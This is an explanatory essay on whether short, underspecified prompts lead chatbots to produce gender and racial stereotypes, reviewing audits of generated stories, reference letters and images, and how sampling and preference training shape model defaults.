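# Prompt Wording and Stereotyped Chatbot Output: The Evidence and the Question of Responsibility

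## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT generate text or images in response to written requests. Some of this output is stereotyped, meaning it ascribes traits or roles to people because of their group. The wording of a request affects how often this happens. One account is that short requests, which leave much unsaid, produce more stereotypes than detailed ones. If that is right, users could avoid part of the problem by adding detail, and this could easily lead to blaming those who don't.

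Suppose two people ask the same chatbot for a reference letter. One types "write a reference letter for Kelly". The other adds that Kelly spent two years in a chemistry laboratory, co-authored a paper and is applying to a doctoral programme. The chatbot must respond to the first request by asking for more information, leaving blanks, or inventing Kelly's subject, achievements, temperament and possibly gender. The second request supplies most of the facts, but the chatbot must still choose which adjectives to use and whether to open with the paper or with how pleasant Kelly was to work with.

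In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked the version of ChatGPT available at the time for letters about "Kelly, a 22 year old female student at UCLA" and about Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university. Kelly's letter praised her "interpersonal skills" and called her a "well-liked member" of the academic community. Joseph's called him a "natural leader", though nothing in either request justified the difference.

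A prompt is the text a user sends. It is underspecified when it leaves open something the answer must settle, and information-rich when it gives details about the person, the task or the setting. Both are matters of degree, since no prompt determines every word of the reply. An open-ended prompt is an underspecified prompt that asks for free writing or an image and names no group, such as a request for a story about a pilot and their cabin crew.

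A model's default is what it fills in when the prompt leaves a detail open. In the pilot story, chatbots will most likely supply a male pilot and a female flight attendant, according to In-Mind's psychology overview *Blaming the biased bot?*. But defaults don't always follow the stereotype. In a 2023 experiment summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, ChatGPT made every professor female in reply to neutral prompts, in both German and English.

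### From prompt to reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes it largely at random, but over millions of sentences the numbers shift until words such as "right" or "back" become likely. The model stores regularities in the sentences, not copies of them. If texts about nurses use "she" more often than "he", the model learns that regularity too.

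Developers then train the model further so that it behaves like an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human demonstrations and preference comparisons to steer the model, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*. This stage can weaken a stereotype if the people comparing responses mark it down, but can leave it unchanged if they don't notice it. Chat training also seems to go with narrower choices. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a test that ran eight underspecified prompts, such as "Think of a food...", fifty times each. In every domain, the chat-trained model concentrated on fewer topics than the base model, which had only the pre-training.

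Once the chatbot is in service, the model reads a system prompt before it reads the user's prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from a deployer, meaning an organisation that builds another company's model into its own service. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that system prompts take precedence over the user's prompt and that most providers keep them confidential. It also cites evidence that a system prompt can introduce bias of its own, by giving the model a role or by passing on information about the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may not know such messages exist.

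ChatGPT can also use stored information about the user. Depending on plan and settings, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and connected services such as Gmail, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that it may use the account name when that seems relevant. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of a newer memory system, compares two responses to the same two-sentence request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT returned a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the hawker centres. With memory, it planned the days around wildlife photography and the user's insistence on strong air conditioning. A prompt with no personal details may therefore reach the model along with a good deal of information about the user, including a name that hints at their gender and that they never typed in that conversation. With image generators, software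 can also expand or alter the request before the generator receives it, a step called prompt rewriting.

The model uses all this to compute a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose that when a story first refers to its pilot, the model gives "he" a probability of 80 percent and "she" 20 percent. One user in five will get a female pilot. Nobody can tell the odds from a single story, so claims about stereotypes in chatbot output are about frequencies over many replies.

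A reader also may not be able to tell from a reply that the model filled a gap in the prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "best guess" behaviour for cases where neither user nor developer has specified a preference. The clearest numbers on how such guesses can go unnoticed come from programming. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test in which models wrote ten programs for each of a set of underspecified tasks. On one group of benchmarks, the ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the tasks. The programs for those tasks all followed one reading, and comparing them gave no sign that another was possible. Code is very different from a story about a pilot, but the story's reader may likewise see no sign that the prompt allowed other versions.

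### Stereotypes and the harm they do

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, for example that women are warm and men take charge. Prejudice is an attitude, such as dislike or contempt, toward people because of their group. Discrimination is conduct that treats people worse because of their group. Someone can hold a stereotype without hostility, or discriminate by following a rule somebody else wrote. The terms "stereotype" and "discrimination" apply fairly easily to chatbots, since generated text can express a stereotype and a decision based on that text can be discriminatory. Whether a language model can have attitudes is a harder question, but the claim about short prompts does not depend on the answer.

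Wording affects how strongly a sentence conveys a stereotype. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts "Women can't drive in the rain" with "She is female and can't drive in the rain". The first attributes the failing to women as a group, while the second describes one woman and ties the failing less firmly to her sex. A reference letter usually contains no sentence about women in general. It might describe Kelly as a joy to work with, which is friendly and may be true. That description becomes evidence of a stereotype when letters generated from the same request with Joseph's name repeatedly emphasize leadership instead.

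Much of the literature uses the looser word "bias". As In-Mind points out, some people apply it to any unequal split between men and women, others only to a split that departs from real-world figures. A chatbot that makes nine out of ten carpenters male is biased by the first definition, but not by the second if the real proportion is similar.

Wan and colleagues also use a distinction from earlier work between representational harm, which lies in how groups are portrayed, and allocational harm, which lies in how decisions distribute jobs, places or money. A bedtime story in which girls comfort and boys explore does representational harm even if no decision depends on it. A reference letter can do both kinds. Research that Wan and colleagues cite on letters written by humans linked gendered language to a higher rate of residency placements for male applicants. If Kelly's professor asks a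 chatbot for a letter and its wording loses her a place, Kelly is harmed by a prompt she didn't write.

### Four ways in which prompts differ

Two prompts for the same task can differ in several ways at once, and it is easy to describe them all as a difference in length.

| What differs | A change to "write a reference letter for Kelly" |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | "Kelly spent two years in a chemistry laboratory and co-authored a paper" |
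| Information about the task and setting | "One page, for a doctoral programme that cares most about research" |
| Identity cues | "Joseph" in place of "Kelly", or an added "she" |
| Instructions and presuppositions | "Avoid gender stereotypes", or "explain why she is too emotional to lead" |

Individuating information means facts about a particular person, as opposed to facts about the person's group. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers isolated this information by giving a model one survey participant's own reactions to three images and asking it to predict the participant's reaction to a fourth. For comparison, they ran a version that supplied only the participant's group identity. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that putting a demographic profile before a question pulled models' answers toward the group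 average. In five of seven models, statistical tests attributed this effect to the demographic details. Replacing the profile with a chat history partly reversed the effect. A longer prompt can therefore produce more stereotyping if the added text is a group label.

A prompt can describe its task and setting without mentioning any person. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model to sort texts into categories. The most minimal prompts barely describe the task and do not list the categories, while the well-specified ones give clear instructions and the full list. A prompt's length is also a poor guide to how much it specifies. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an analysis of people seeking advice from chatbots, distinguishes users who ask a vague question briefly and in the first person from users who ask a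 diffuse one within a long monologue. The short prompts drew substantially more requests for clarification, although the monologues were also underspecified, if less visibly.

An identity cue is anything in the text that hints at a person's group, such as a name, a dialect or a pronoun. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories from prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. Across about 63,000 stories, those for sons contained 8.5 percent more words of agency (initiative, assertiveness) and 6.7 percent fewer words of communion (care, closeness). The prompts were equally minimal and gave no hint of what the child liked. Writing style can also be a cue. Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026) reports research at Johns Hopkins University in which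 chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women.

Prompts also differ in what they instruct or take for granted. A loaded prompt presupposes or requests a prejudiced conclusion, while a fairness instruction tells the model to avoid stereotypes or bias. Penn State (2026) describes an image-generation tool that warns users about bias as they type and suggests more inclusive wording. If the reworded prompt produces a less stereotyped picture, the request for inclusiveness may be the cause, even if the prompt also became longer.

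Asking for detail is also different from supplying it. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 asked ChatGPT for a story about poverty in New York and at first saw nothing biased. When its staff asked for more about the characters, ChatGPT made the father a drug addict involved in crime. Their request both lengthened the conversation and required the model to invent more.

The claim that "minimal prompts produce more stereotypes" concerns how much information a prompt contains about the person, the task and the setting. A clean test would hold the name, pronouns and instructions fixed and vary only the details about the person's record or the task and setting. The bare prompt about Kelly, the 22-year-old, fits that test poorly because it includes nothing she has done but explicitly specifies her sex. A prompt containing only "Kelly" would be shorter and have a weaker identity cue.

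### A weak and a strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that, on average and for some tasks, prompts with less information about the person and the task produce stereotyped output more often than prompts with more. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) lends this some support. It found that story prompts that included stereotypical attributes produced less gender bias than neutral prompts, whichever gender the attributes were associated with.

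The strong form is that the user's lack of effort causes the stereotype. Evidence for the weak form does not establish this larger claim. A short prompt leaves details unspecified, but the training, the system prompt and the random draw determine which details the chatbot supplies, and ChatGPT's all-female professors show that these need not be stereotyped. The strong form also implies that enough detail would have prevented the stereotype, but Wan and colleagues still found gendered wording in letters based on full biographies. Finally, it equates brevity with carelessness, although a parent who asks for a bedtime story may leave the plot open on purpose because they want the chatbot to invent one.

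Someone who accepts the weak form can advise users to add detail and still hold the developer responsible for the default, much as one can recommend seat belts without blaming a crash on an unbelted passenger. Under the strong form, the user is at fault from the start. The strong form also assumes that a chatbot will respond to a request with little detail by guessing, which is partly a design choice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it wrote that its models "usually guess what the user intended". If a chatbot instead asked the professor for Kelly's record, the same short prompt would lead to an information-rich one.

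## Why a short prompt might bring out stereotypes

The most common explanation is based on conditional probability, which here means the probability of each next word given the text so far. If a prompt asks for a story about a female pilot, the pilot will nearly always be a woman, but if it doesn't specify the pilot's gender, the model falls back on whatever its training has associated with pilots.

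Some invented numbers show how a detail can shift the result. Suppose that, given only the word "pilot", a model makes the character male nine times out of ten, so the odds are 9 to 1. The user then adds a detail that goes with female characters nine times as often as with male ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the detail's probabilities in the two cases:

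odds of a man = 9 × P(detail given a man) / P(detail given a woman) = 9 × 1/9 = 1

The odds are now even. A detail equally common among men and women, such as a noon departure, would have left them at 9 to 1, however long it was. A detail three times as common among men would have raised them to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent male. On this account, a prompt's length has no effect by itself, and some details strengthen the default.

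The same arithmetic limits how much added detail can change the overall share of men. Suppose there are 1,000 pilots, 900 of them men, and a detail that fits 45 of the men and 45 of the 100 women. When users mention that detail, the model is equally likely to produce a man or a woman. When users say the detail doesn't apply, they are describing the other 910 pilots, of whom 94 percent are men. If all 1,000 users accurately say whether the detail applies and none states the pilot's gender, the model still produces 900 men, although its guesses fit the individual pilots better.

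When a model writes a reference letter, the missing detail it has to fill in is more often an adjective than a gender. If the prompt contains only Kelly's name, the model chooses between "warm" and "driven" partly based on its associations with that name. If the prompt adds that she designed her own experiments, the model has direct evidence for "driven", and the name should affect the choice less. The name can still have some effect because the model conditions on both the name and the record.

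### Where the defaults come from

Defaults do not simply copy the world or the training text. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about characters in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women typically made up 65 to more than 80 percent of the main characters. In GPT-2 XL, which predates intensive chat training, men made up 82 percent. Yet when the researchers ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the order for all ten newer models was closer to people's stereotypes than to US labour statistics. A user who asks for a story about a lawyer may well get a woman, even though the model's stories still follow the stereotyped order across occupations.

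Chen and colleagues suspect that chat training raised the number of women. Their comparison with GPT-2 XL can't settle this, since that model also differs from the newer ones in size and data. There is firmer evidence that later training can create a default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and the name Elias, to a small set of 3,053 stories that a developer chose for one open model's post-training data (the material used after pre-training).

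Other defaults seem to come from something many models share. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten providers and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Overlapping training text would explain this, but so would similar chat training methods.

### How sampling can exaggerate a default

When a sampling program picks each word, a setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly it favours the likelier options. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. In an invented example, a model writing a story about a pilot gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" a probability of 0.1. At T = 0.5, the power is 2, so these become 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling raises "he" to about 0.99. The pilot would then be a woman in about one story in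 eighty, instead of one in ten.

The effect is often smaller in real stories, which involve many word choices. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B on stories about 60 occupations. Women were 78.6 percent of the protagonists at a temperature of 1 and 81.7 percent when the program always took the likeliest word. The pooled figure doesn't show that always taking the likeliest word gives the same story each time for a given prompt, so a user who tries again will never see an alternative.

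Other tests of temperature gave mixed results. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), the link between one model's pronoun choices and cultural stereotypes weakened at a higher temperature when no earlier pronoun had primed the model, as expected from the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that temperature barely affected which sex four chatbots assigned to patients in clinical cases. The choice of chatbot mattered far more. At the same temperature, ChatGPT made 70 percent of the patients female and Gemini 36 percent. Raising the temperature can also do harm. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that settings that produced more varied text also produced more text with negative sentiment.

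In diffusion language models, a newer type of model, the sampler can even reverse a default. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order the sampler determines. Che and colleagues found that one of them, LLaDA, gave a 66 percent probability that the manager in a story was a woman, yet with the same prompt its standard sampler produced a female manager in only 21 percent of stories. The sampler fills in the highest-confidence words first, and in LLaDA those words lean male, so they often tilt the story toward a male manager before the first pronoun is filled in.

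### How training can narrow the choice

Preference training may strengthen a default before sampling begins. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* why this can turn a slight preference into a strong one. If one kind of response scores higher than another by Δ, the best solution to the training problem multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the pilot example, the odds start at 9 to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters slightly prefer the expected pilot, so that Δ is 0.1. The odds then rise to about 24 to 1 if β is 10, and to about 180 to 1 if β is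 30.

Raters may well prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they do so systematically, and that this is a major cause of narrow output. Male pilots are more familiar in fiction than female ones, so raters could favour them without meaning to reward a stereotype. The point about pilots is an inference from the paper's result, which concerns typical text in general.

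Dierking and colleagues also trained three language models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. On neutral questions, the models came to give mostly the trained side's answers, even on topics that the training had left out. They also became worse at giving the other side's answer when a prompt explicitly asked for it. If gender defaults behave in the same way, heavy training could both produce the stereotype and make models less responsive to the details that a user adds to avoid it. Further training partly reversed this loss. After practice at recognising which answer expressed which view, one model followed such instructions over 90 percent of the time and largely kept its trained default.

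Image generation offers a more direct example of a default that persists even when the prompt is specific. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that, given neutral prompts, the generator Qwen-Image produced the stereotype in 52.5 percent of images and its opposite in 5.4 percent. When prompts explicitly asked for the opposite, the stereotype still appeared in 31.0 percent of images in cases where every neutral image had shown it, compared with 2.8 percent where none had. In the simple probability account, an explicit request should have determined what the image showed.

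Other stages of training besides preference training also narrow output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much responses to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of training the open model Olmo 3. The ordinary chat version kept 34 percent of the original variety. Imitating example responses had reduced variety by 38 percentage points, and preference training by a further 23. The narrower versions' stories beat the original model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, which helps explain why developers accept the loss of variety. Training doesn't always narrow output, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give responses that are more varied than the material they are meant to match.

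Developers could try to reward responses that avoid stereotypes, but the reward model must then recognise stereotypes while still judging whether a response fits the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models a short context and compared their scores for a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an irrelevant one. All five models they examined in detail scored the stereotypical continuation higher for gender and the anti-stereotypical one higher for religion. In several cases these tendencies nearly cancelled out, so the overall score looked neutral.

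Across 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly tended to have a weaker preference for text that fitted the context (a rank correlation of 0.63). The clearest case was InternLM2-7B, which scored the irrelevant sentence above the coherent stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs, while four other models scored the coherent sentence higher in 87 to 95 percent. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid stereotypes partly by responding less to what the user wrote. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train one, and InternLM2-7B behaved like the other four models once the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. The trade-off is a reason for caution about easy fixes, though the evidence for it is still limited.

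### Guesses the user does not see

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) found that models showed little uncertainty when interpreting sentences such as "The bag is on the chair. It is green", where either the bag or the chair could be green. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), models overlooked the ambiguity of test sentences 95 percent of the time but recognised it when asked about it directly. The same models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation stereotypically associated with a person's gender.

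*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that models often settled on one reading of a vague programming task, and that this consistency can be misleading. One task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. On one benchmark, all ten programs agreed on a wrong reading in 10 to 11 percent of the original tasks and in 23 to 55 percent of the deliberately vague versions. On average, though, vagueness made the programs 2.79 times as varied, so models don't always settle on a single reading.

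This is only an analogy for stereotypes, because a program can be tested against the reading its author intended, while a pilot in a story has no correct gender. The experiment also didn't examine whether preference training caused the convergence.

Models sometimes meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some requirements and omitted the rest. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That figure rose to 70.7 percent for formatting requirements but fell to 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

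Yang and colleagues found that performance on a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt didn't state it. When developers updated a model, performance was also almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20 percent on unstated requirements as on stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, and nobody would have learned of the change from their own prompt. The study did not measure stereotypes, but most users also expect even-handedness without asking for it. If it behaves like the other unstated requirements, a bare prompt that gives a balanced story this month may not do so after the next update. Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19 percent as prompts accumulated requirements.

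### The comparison with people

Psychologists have long studied a similar question in people, whether knowing more about an individual reduces stereotyping. In *Sex Stereotypes and Social Judgment* (1980), Locksley and colleagues found that participants who learned of a single assertive or passive act judged a person's assertiveness by the act, and hardly at all by the person's sex. In Fiske and Neuberg's continuum model (1990), people begin with a category and move toward the individual's own attributes if they have enough attention and motivation. Kunda and Thagard (1996) rejected that sequence and proposed that people use stereotypes and information about the individual at the same time, with each affecting how they interpret the other. In their model, the information about the individual often dominates.

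Researchers disagree about how far information about an individual weakens stereotypes. *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information* (Kunda and Sherman-Williams, 1993) reports two experiments in which stereotypes still affected judgements when the information was ambiguous. People may already have used a stereotype to interpret the facts, even if they set it aside when they form their final impression. Similarly, a chatbot could turn "Spoke up often in laboratory meetings" into confidence in Joseph's letter and abrasiveness in Kelly's, although both prompts contain the same words.

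*In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* more directly challenges the idea that less information means more stereotyping. A person's gender did not influence participants' judgements more when the facts about that person were less informative. Its influence was small to begin with, although participants still used gender stereotypes in their judgements.

The analogy with models is weak in other ways. Fiske and Neuberg's account depends on attention and motivation, and a chatbot doesn't read a reference request less carefully because it is busy. A person can also hear about a pilot without deciding on the pilot's gender, but a chatbot writing a story about one soon needs a name or a pronoun. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* adds evidence that facts about an individual have less effect on models than on people. The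 model's predictions varied more when researchers supplied a participant's own earlier reactions than when they supplied only a group identity, but they still varied much less than real people's responses. The paper attributes this to the models' architecture and rules out better prompting as a remedy, which goes too far because comparing prompts can't show that architecture is the cause.

### The rival account

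Longer prompts may also increase stereotyping, because people rarely add facts that carry no hint of a person's group. A fuller request for a reference letter may include a pronoun, a women's college or a softball scholarship, each of which can trigger the model's gender associations. This is consistent with the probability account, since adding "she" specifies the candidate's gender but also changes the probability of every adjective that follows. The output may no longer reflect a stereotype about who does the job, but it may now reflect one about what such a person is like.

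Users can disclose a cue without meaning to. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences with matching content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. For the African American English sentences, the models inferred limited formal education and a working-class background. The experiment was small, and the same models showed almost no difference when asked how likely the speaker was to cause trouble. Still, a longer message gives a model more dialect to react to.

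The other part of the rival account is compliance. Chat training rewards models for going along with what users seem to want, and a longer prompt has more room for assumptions about the answer. A loaded prompt is the extreme case. Context may also make a model more likely to give a decisive answer. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) added scenario details to questions that test for social bias. With the original context, eight models answered decisively about 24 to 33 percent of the time and otherwise tended to abstain. With the added details, the rate reached 60.8 percent in some categories. These figures don't measure stereotyping, since a decisive answer can go against the stereotype, but a model that abstains less has more chances to stereotype.

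### Observations that would separate the accounts

A test that separates these two explanations has to add one kind of material to the prompt at a time. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) offers a suitable design, comparing a minimal prompt with versions that add unrelated padding, general social background or material tied to the decision. If this design were adapted to stereotypes, the two explanations would predict different results.

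| Addition to a bare prompt | If missing information is the main problem | If cues and framing are the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated background, such as the weather | No change | No change |
| The person's record, with name and pronouns fixed | Less stereotyping | No change, or more if the record hints at a group |
| A name or pronoun alone | Less guessing about who the person is | More stereotyped description |
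| An assumption about the group | Little change unless it fills a gap | Output follows the assumption |

If padding alone changed the amount of stereotyping, neither account would explain it, and researchers would have to look at length itself.

The record is the most useful row, but only if the test compares two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot given bare prompts calls Kelly "warm" in 60 percent of letters and Joseph in 40 percent. Researchers then add the same laboratory record to both prompts. If the figures fall to 35 and 30 percent, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, as the missing-information account predicts. If they fall to 45 and 15 percent, the gap has grown to 30 points, as it would if the longer prompt gave the chatbot more details to treat differently depending on the name. Kelly's letters became less stereotyped in both cases, so a test of her letters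 alone would count both as successes for the longer prompt.

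## Audits of stories and images made from open-ended requests

Much of the evidence about short prompts comes from audits, in which researchers send a model the same request many times and count who appears in the output and in what roles. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) is an audit of 500,000 very short stories. "Laissez-faire" refers to prompts that leave the model to choose who the characters are.

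### Half a million stories

The researchers collected the stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They wrote 100 prompts for 50 everyday scenarios: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 between friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each model responded to each prompt 1,000 times at its default settings. The prompts asked for stories of at most 100 words about "American" characters, and none mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation.

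Every scenario had a neutral version and a version in which the characters had unequal power. In a school scenario, the neutral prompt might describe a student who excels in science class, and the unequal prompt might describe a star student who mentors a struggling student. In a work scenario, the neutral prompt described a doctor on an overtime shift, and the unequal prompt described a doctor who treats a patient in need.

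Most stories gave characters only a first name, so the researchers inferred race from names. They used the registration records of 27 million Florida voters, who report their own race. In those records, 88.0 percent of people called John are white, so a story about a John counted as 0.88 of a white character, with the rest divided among other groups. For Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander names, which the Florida records don't separate out, they used Wikipedia. This method gives a reasonable estimate over thousands of stories, though it can't establish the race of any one character.

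Two ratios summarise the results:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

The researchers calculated the ratio of each group's share of characters in the neutral stories to its share of the population, mostly using US Census figures. White characters made up between 71.0 and 84.1 percent of the total, depending on the model and setting, compared with 59.3 percent of the population. The median ratio for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, so even the best represented of them appeared about a third less often than their share of the population would predict. Women were slightly overrepresented, at 1.07. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and fewer than 3 percent of the romantic couples were anything other than a man and a woman.

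The unequal prompts produced many more minority characters, mainly as the person who needed help. The counts for some common names in the school stories show this. Each column covers 75,000 stories.

| Name | Neutral prompt | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
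| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18 percent of the stories and the star in about half a percent. Amari, which mostly belongs to Black people in the Florida records, was the star more often than the struggling student, but largely because PaLM 2 repeatedly used the name for its star students.

The paper's most striking ratios need careful reading because they can depend on very few stories. For male Latino names in Claude 2.0's school stories, the subordination ratio reached 1,308.6. In a short 2025 version of the paper, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. One more star student called Juan would have halved that ratio. The overall pattern is more informative. The researchers compared 120 combinations of model, setting, gender and minority group, and found the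 minority names more common in the subordinate role in 104 of them. White names were more common in that role in 1 of 30 combinations.

Gender patterns varied more with the setting. White women were about four times as common among the star students as among the struggling ones, while at work white men tended to have the dominant role. In stories about money in a relationship between a man and a woman, the man was in the stronger position 66.4 percent of the time.

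The researchers also read a sample of the stories. In one by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class even though Spanish is her native language. In one by PaLM 2, an Indian employee called Priya is "grateful" for John's help and learns quickly. Nothing in Priya's story is hostile, so a program that searched for insults would not flag it. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), an audit of how generated stories portray older people, likewise notes that a text's assumptions about a person can do harm even when its language is neutral or positive.

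These results show that users can get stereotyped casting without asking for it. They are much weaker evidence about whether short prompts are the reason, because the audit had no detailed prompts for comparison. It compared only neutral and unequal prompts, and the unequal ones contained more information about the situation. If only the amount of information mattered, the unequal prompts should have produced less stereotyping.

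That is only weak evidence against the claim, though, because the unequal prompts also introduced a second person, described only as struggling, ill or short of money. The neutral school prompts had no such role for Maria to fill. A third version could have explained, for example, that the struggling student had missed a term through illness, without hinting at their race. If Maria then appeared less often in that role, it would support the missing-information account.

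### Repeats with other models

The audit has since appeared in *Nature Communications* under a new title. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a nationality other than American. In the unequal stories, they found 8,919 references to such characters in subordinate roles and 145 in dominant ones, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. No African nationality appeared in a dominant role. Italians accounted for 42 percent of the dominant references, almost always as someone of Italian descent teaching a friend or partner to cook.

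Part of that ratio comes from the wording of the prompts, which described the mentor, doctor or lender as American and left the other person's nationality open. A foreign character therefore fitted more easily into the subordinate role. Nguyen and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second study with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. This time the dominant character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave a character some other nationality, and that character was always the subordinate one.

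Prompts about someone from the United States produced 21 foreigners in need of help in 1,500 stories, or 1.4 percent. For all other countries combined, the rate was about 0.05 percent. American settings therefore seem to make this model more likely to add such a character, although these characters are still rare.

Nguyen and colleagues also compare the 1.4 percent with 1.8 percent in the original stories and conclude that the change of model made little difference. But the 1.8 percent is a share of all 500,000 stories, half of which came from neutral prompts with no subordinate role. Among the 250,000 unequal stories, the rate was 3.6 percent. The newer model therefore produced these characters less than half as often, although the change in wording from "American" to "from the United States" may have contributed.

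*StereoTales* covers 23 recent models, but its prompts are not fully open-ended. Each gives the protagonist one attribute, such as a low income, and the model invents the rest. *StereoTales* counted an association when two attributes occurred together at least twice as often as expected by chance, and asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. All the models tended to give low-income characters little education and non-binary characters careers in the arts. Even the least biased models produced 20 to 30 harmful associations.

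The defaults varied widely, even between models from the same company. GPT-5.4 made 60 percent of its protagonists women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60 percent of them men. An audit of the 2023 models is therefore a poor guide to how a particular chatbot will respond to the same prompt now.

A chatbot's stories can also have a default plot. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined 11,800 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote from prompts naming only a nationality, such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", to see whether the model used the same narrative pattern for every nationality. The researchers also generated 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt, which provide a useful baseline for judging what naming a country changes.

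### Pictures that ignored the prompt

An image of a lawyer's face has to show details that a story can leave out, such as age and skin colour. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), an early and influential audit, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for 100 photos of the faces of people in each of ten occupations. They classified every image of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant as female, and 99 percent of the software developers as white. In the United States, 56 percent of software developers are white.

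A program classified each image by comparing it with averages taken from photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. It made the comparison with CLIP, a model that is also a component of Stable Diffusion. The figures therefore reflect how CLIP groups the faces, and human viewers might have classified some of them differently.

Bianchi and colleagues also added details to their prompts to counter the stereotypes. The prompt "a white poor person" still produced mostly people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes. When they asked for an African man and his mansion, Stable Diffusion produced a simple or broken-down house. Adding "from diverse cultures" made images of software developers more varied but made little difference to images of terrorists.

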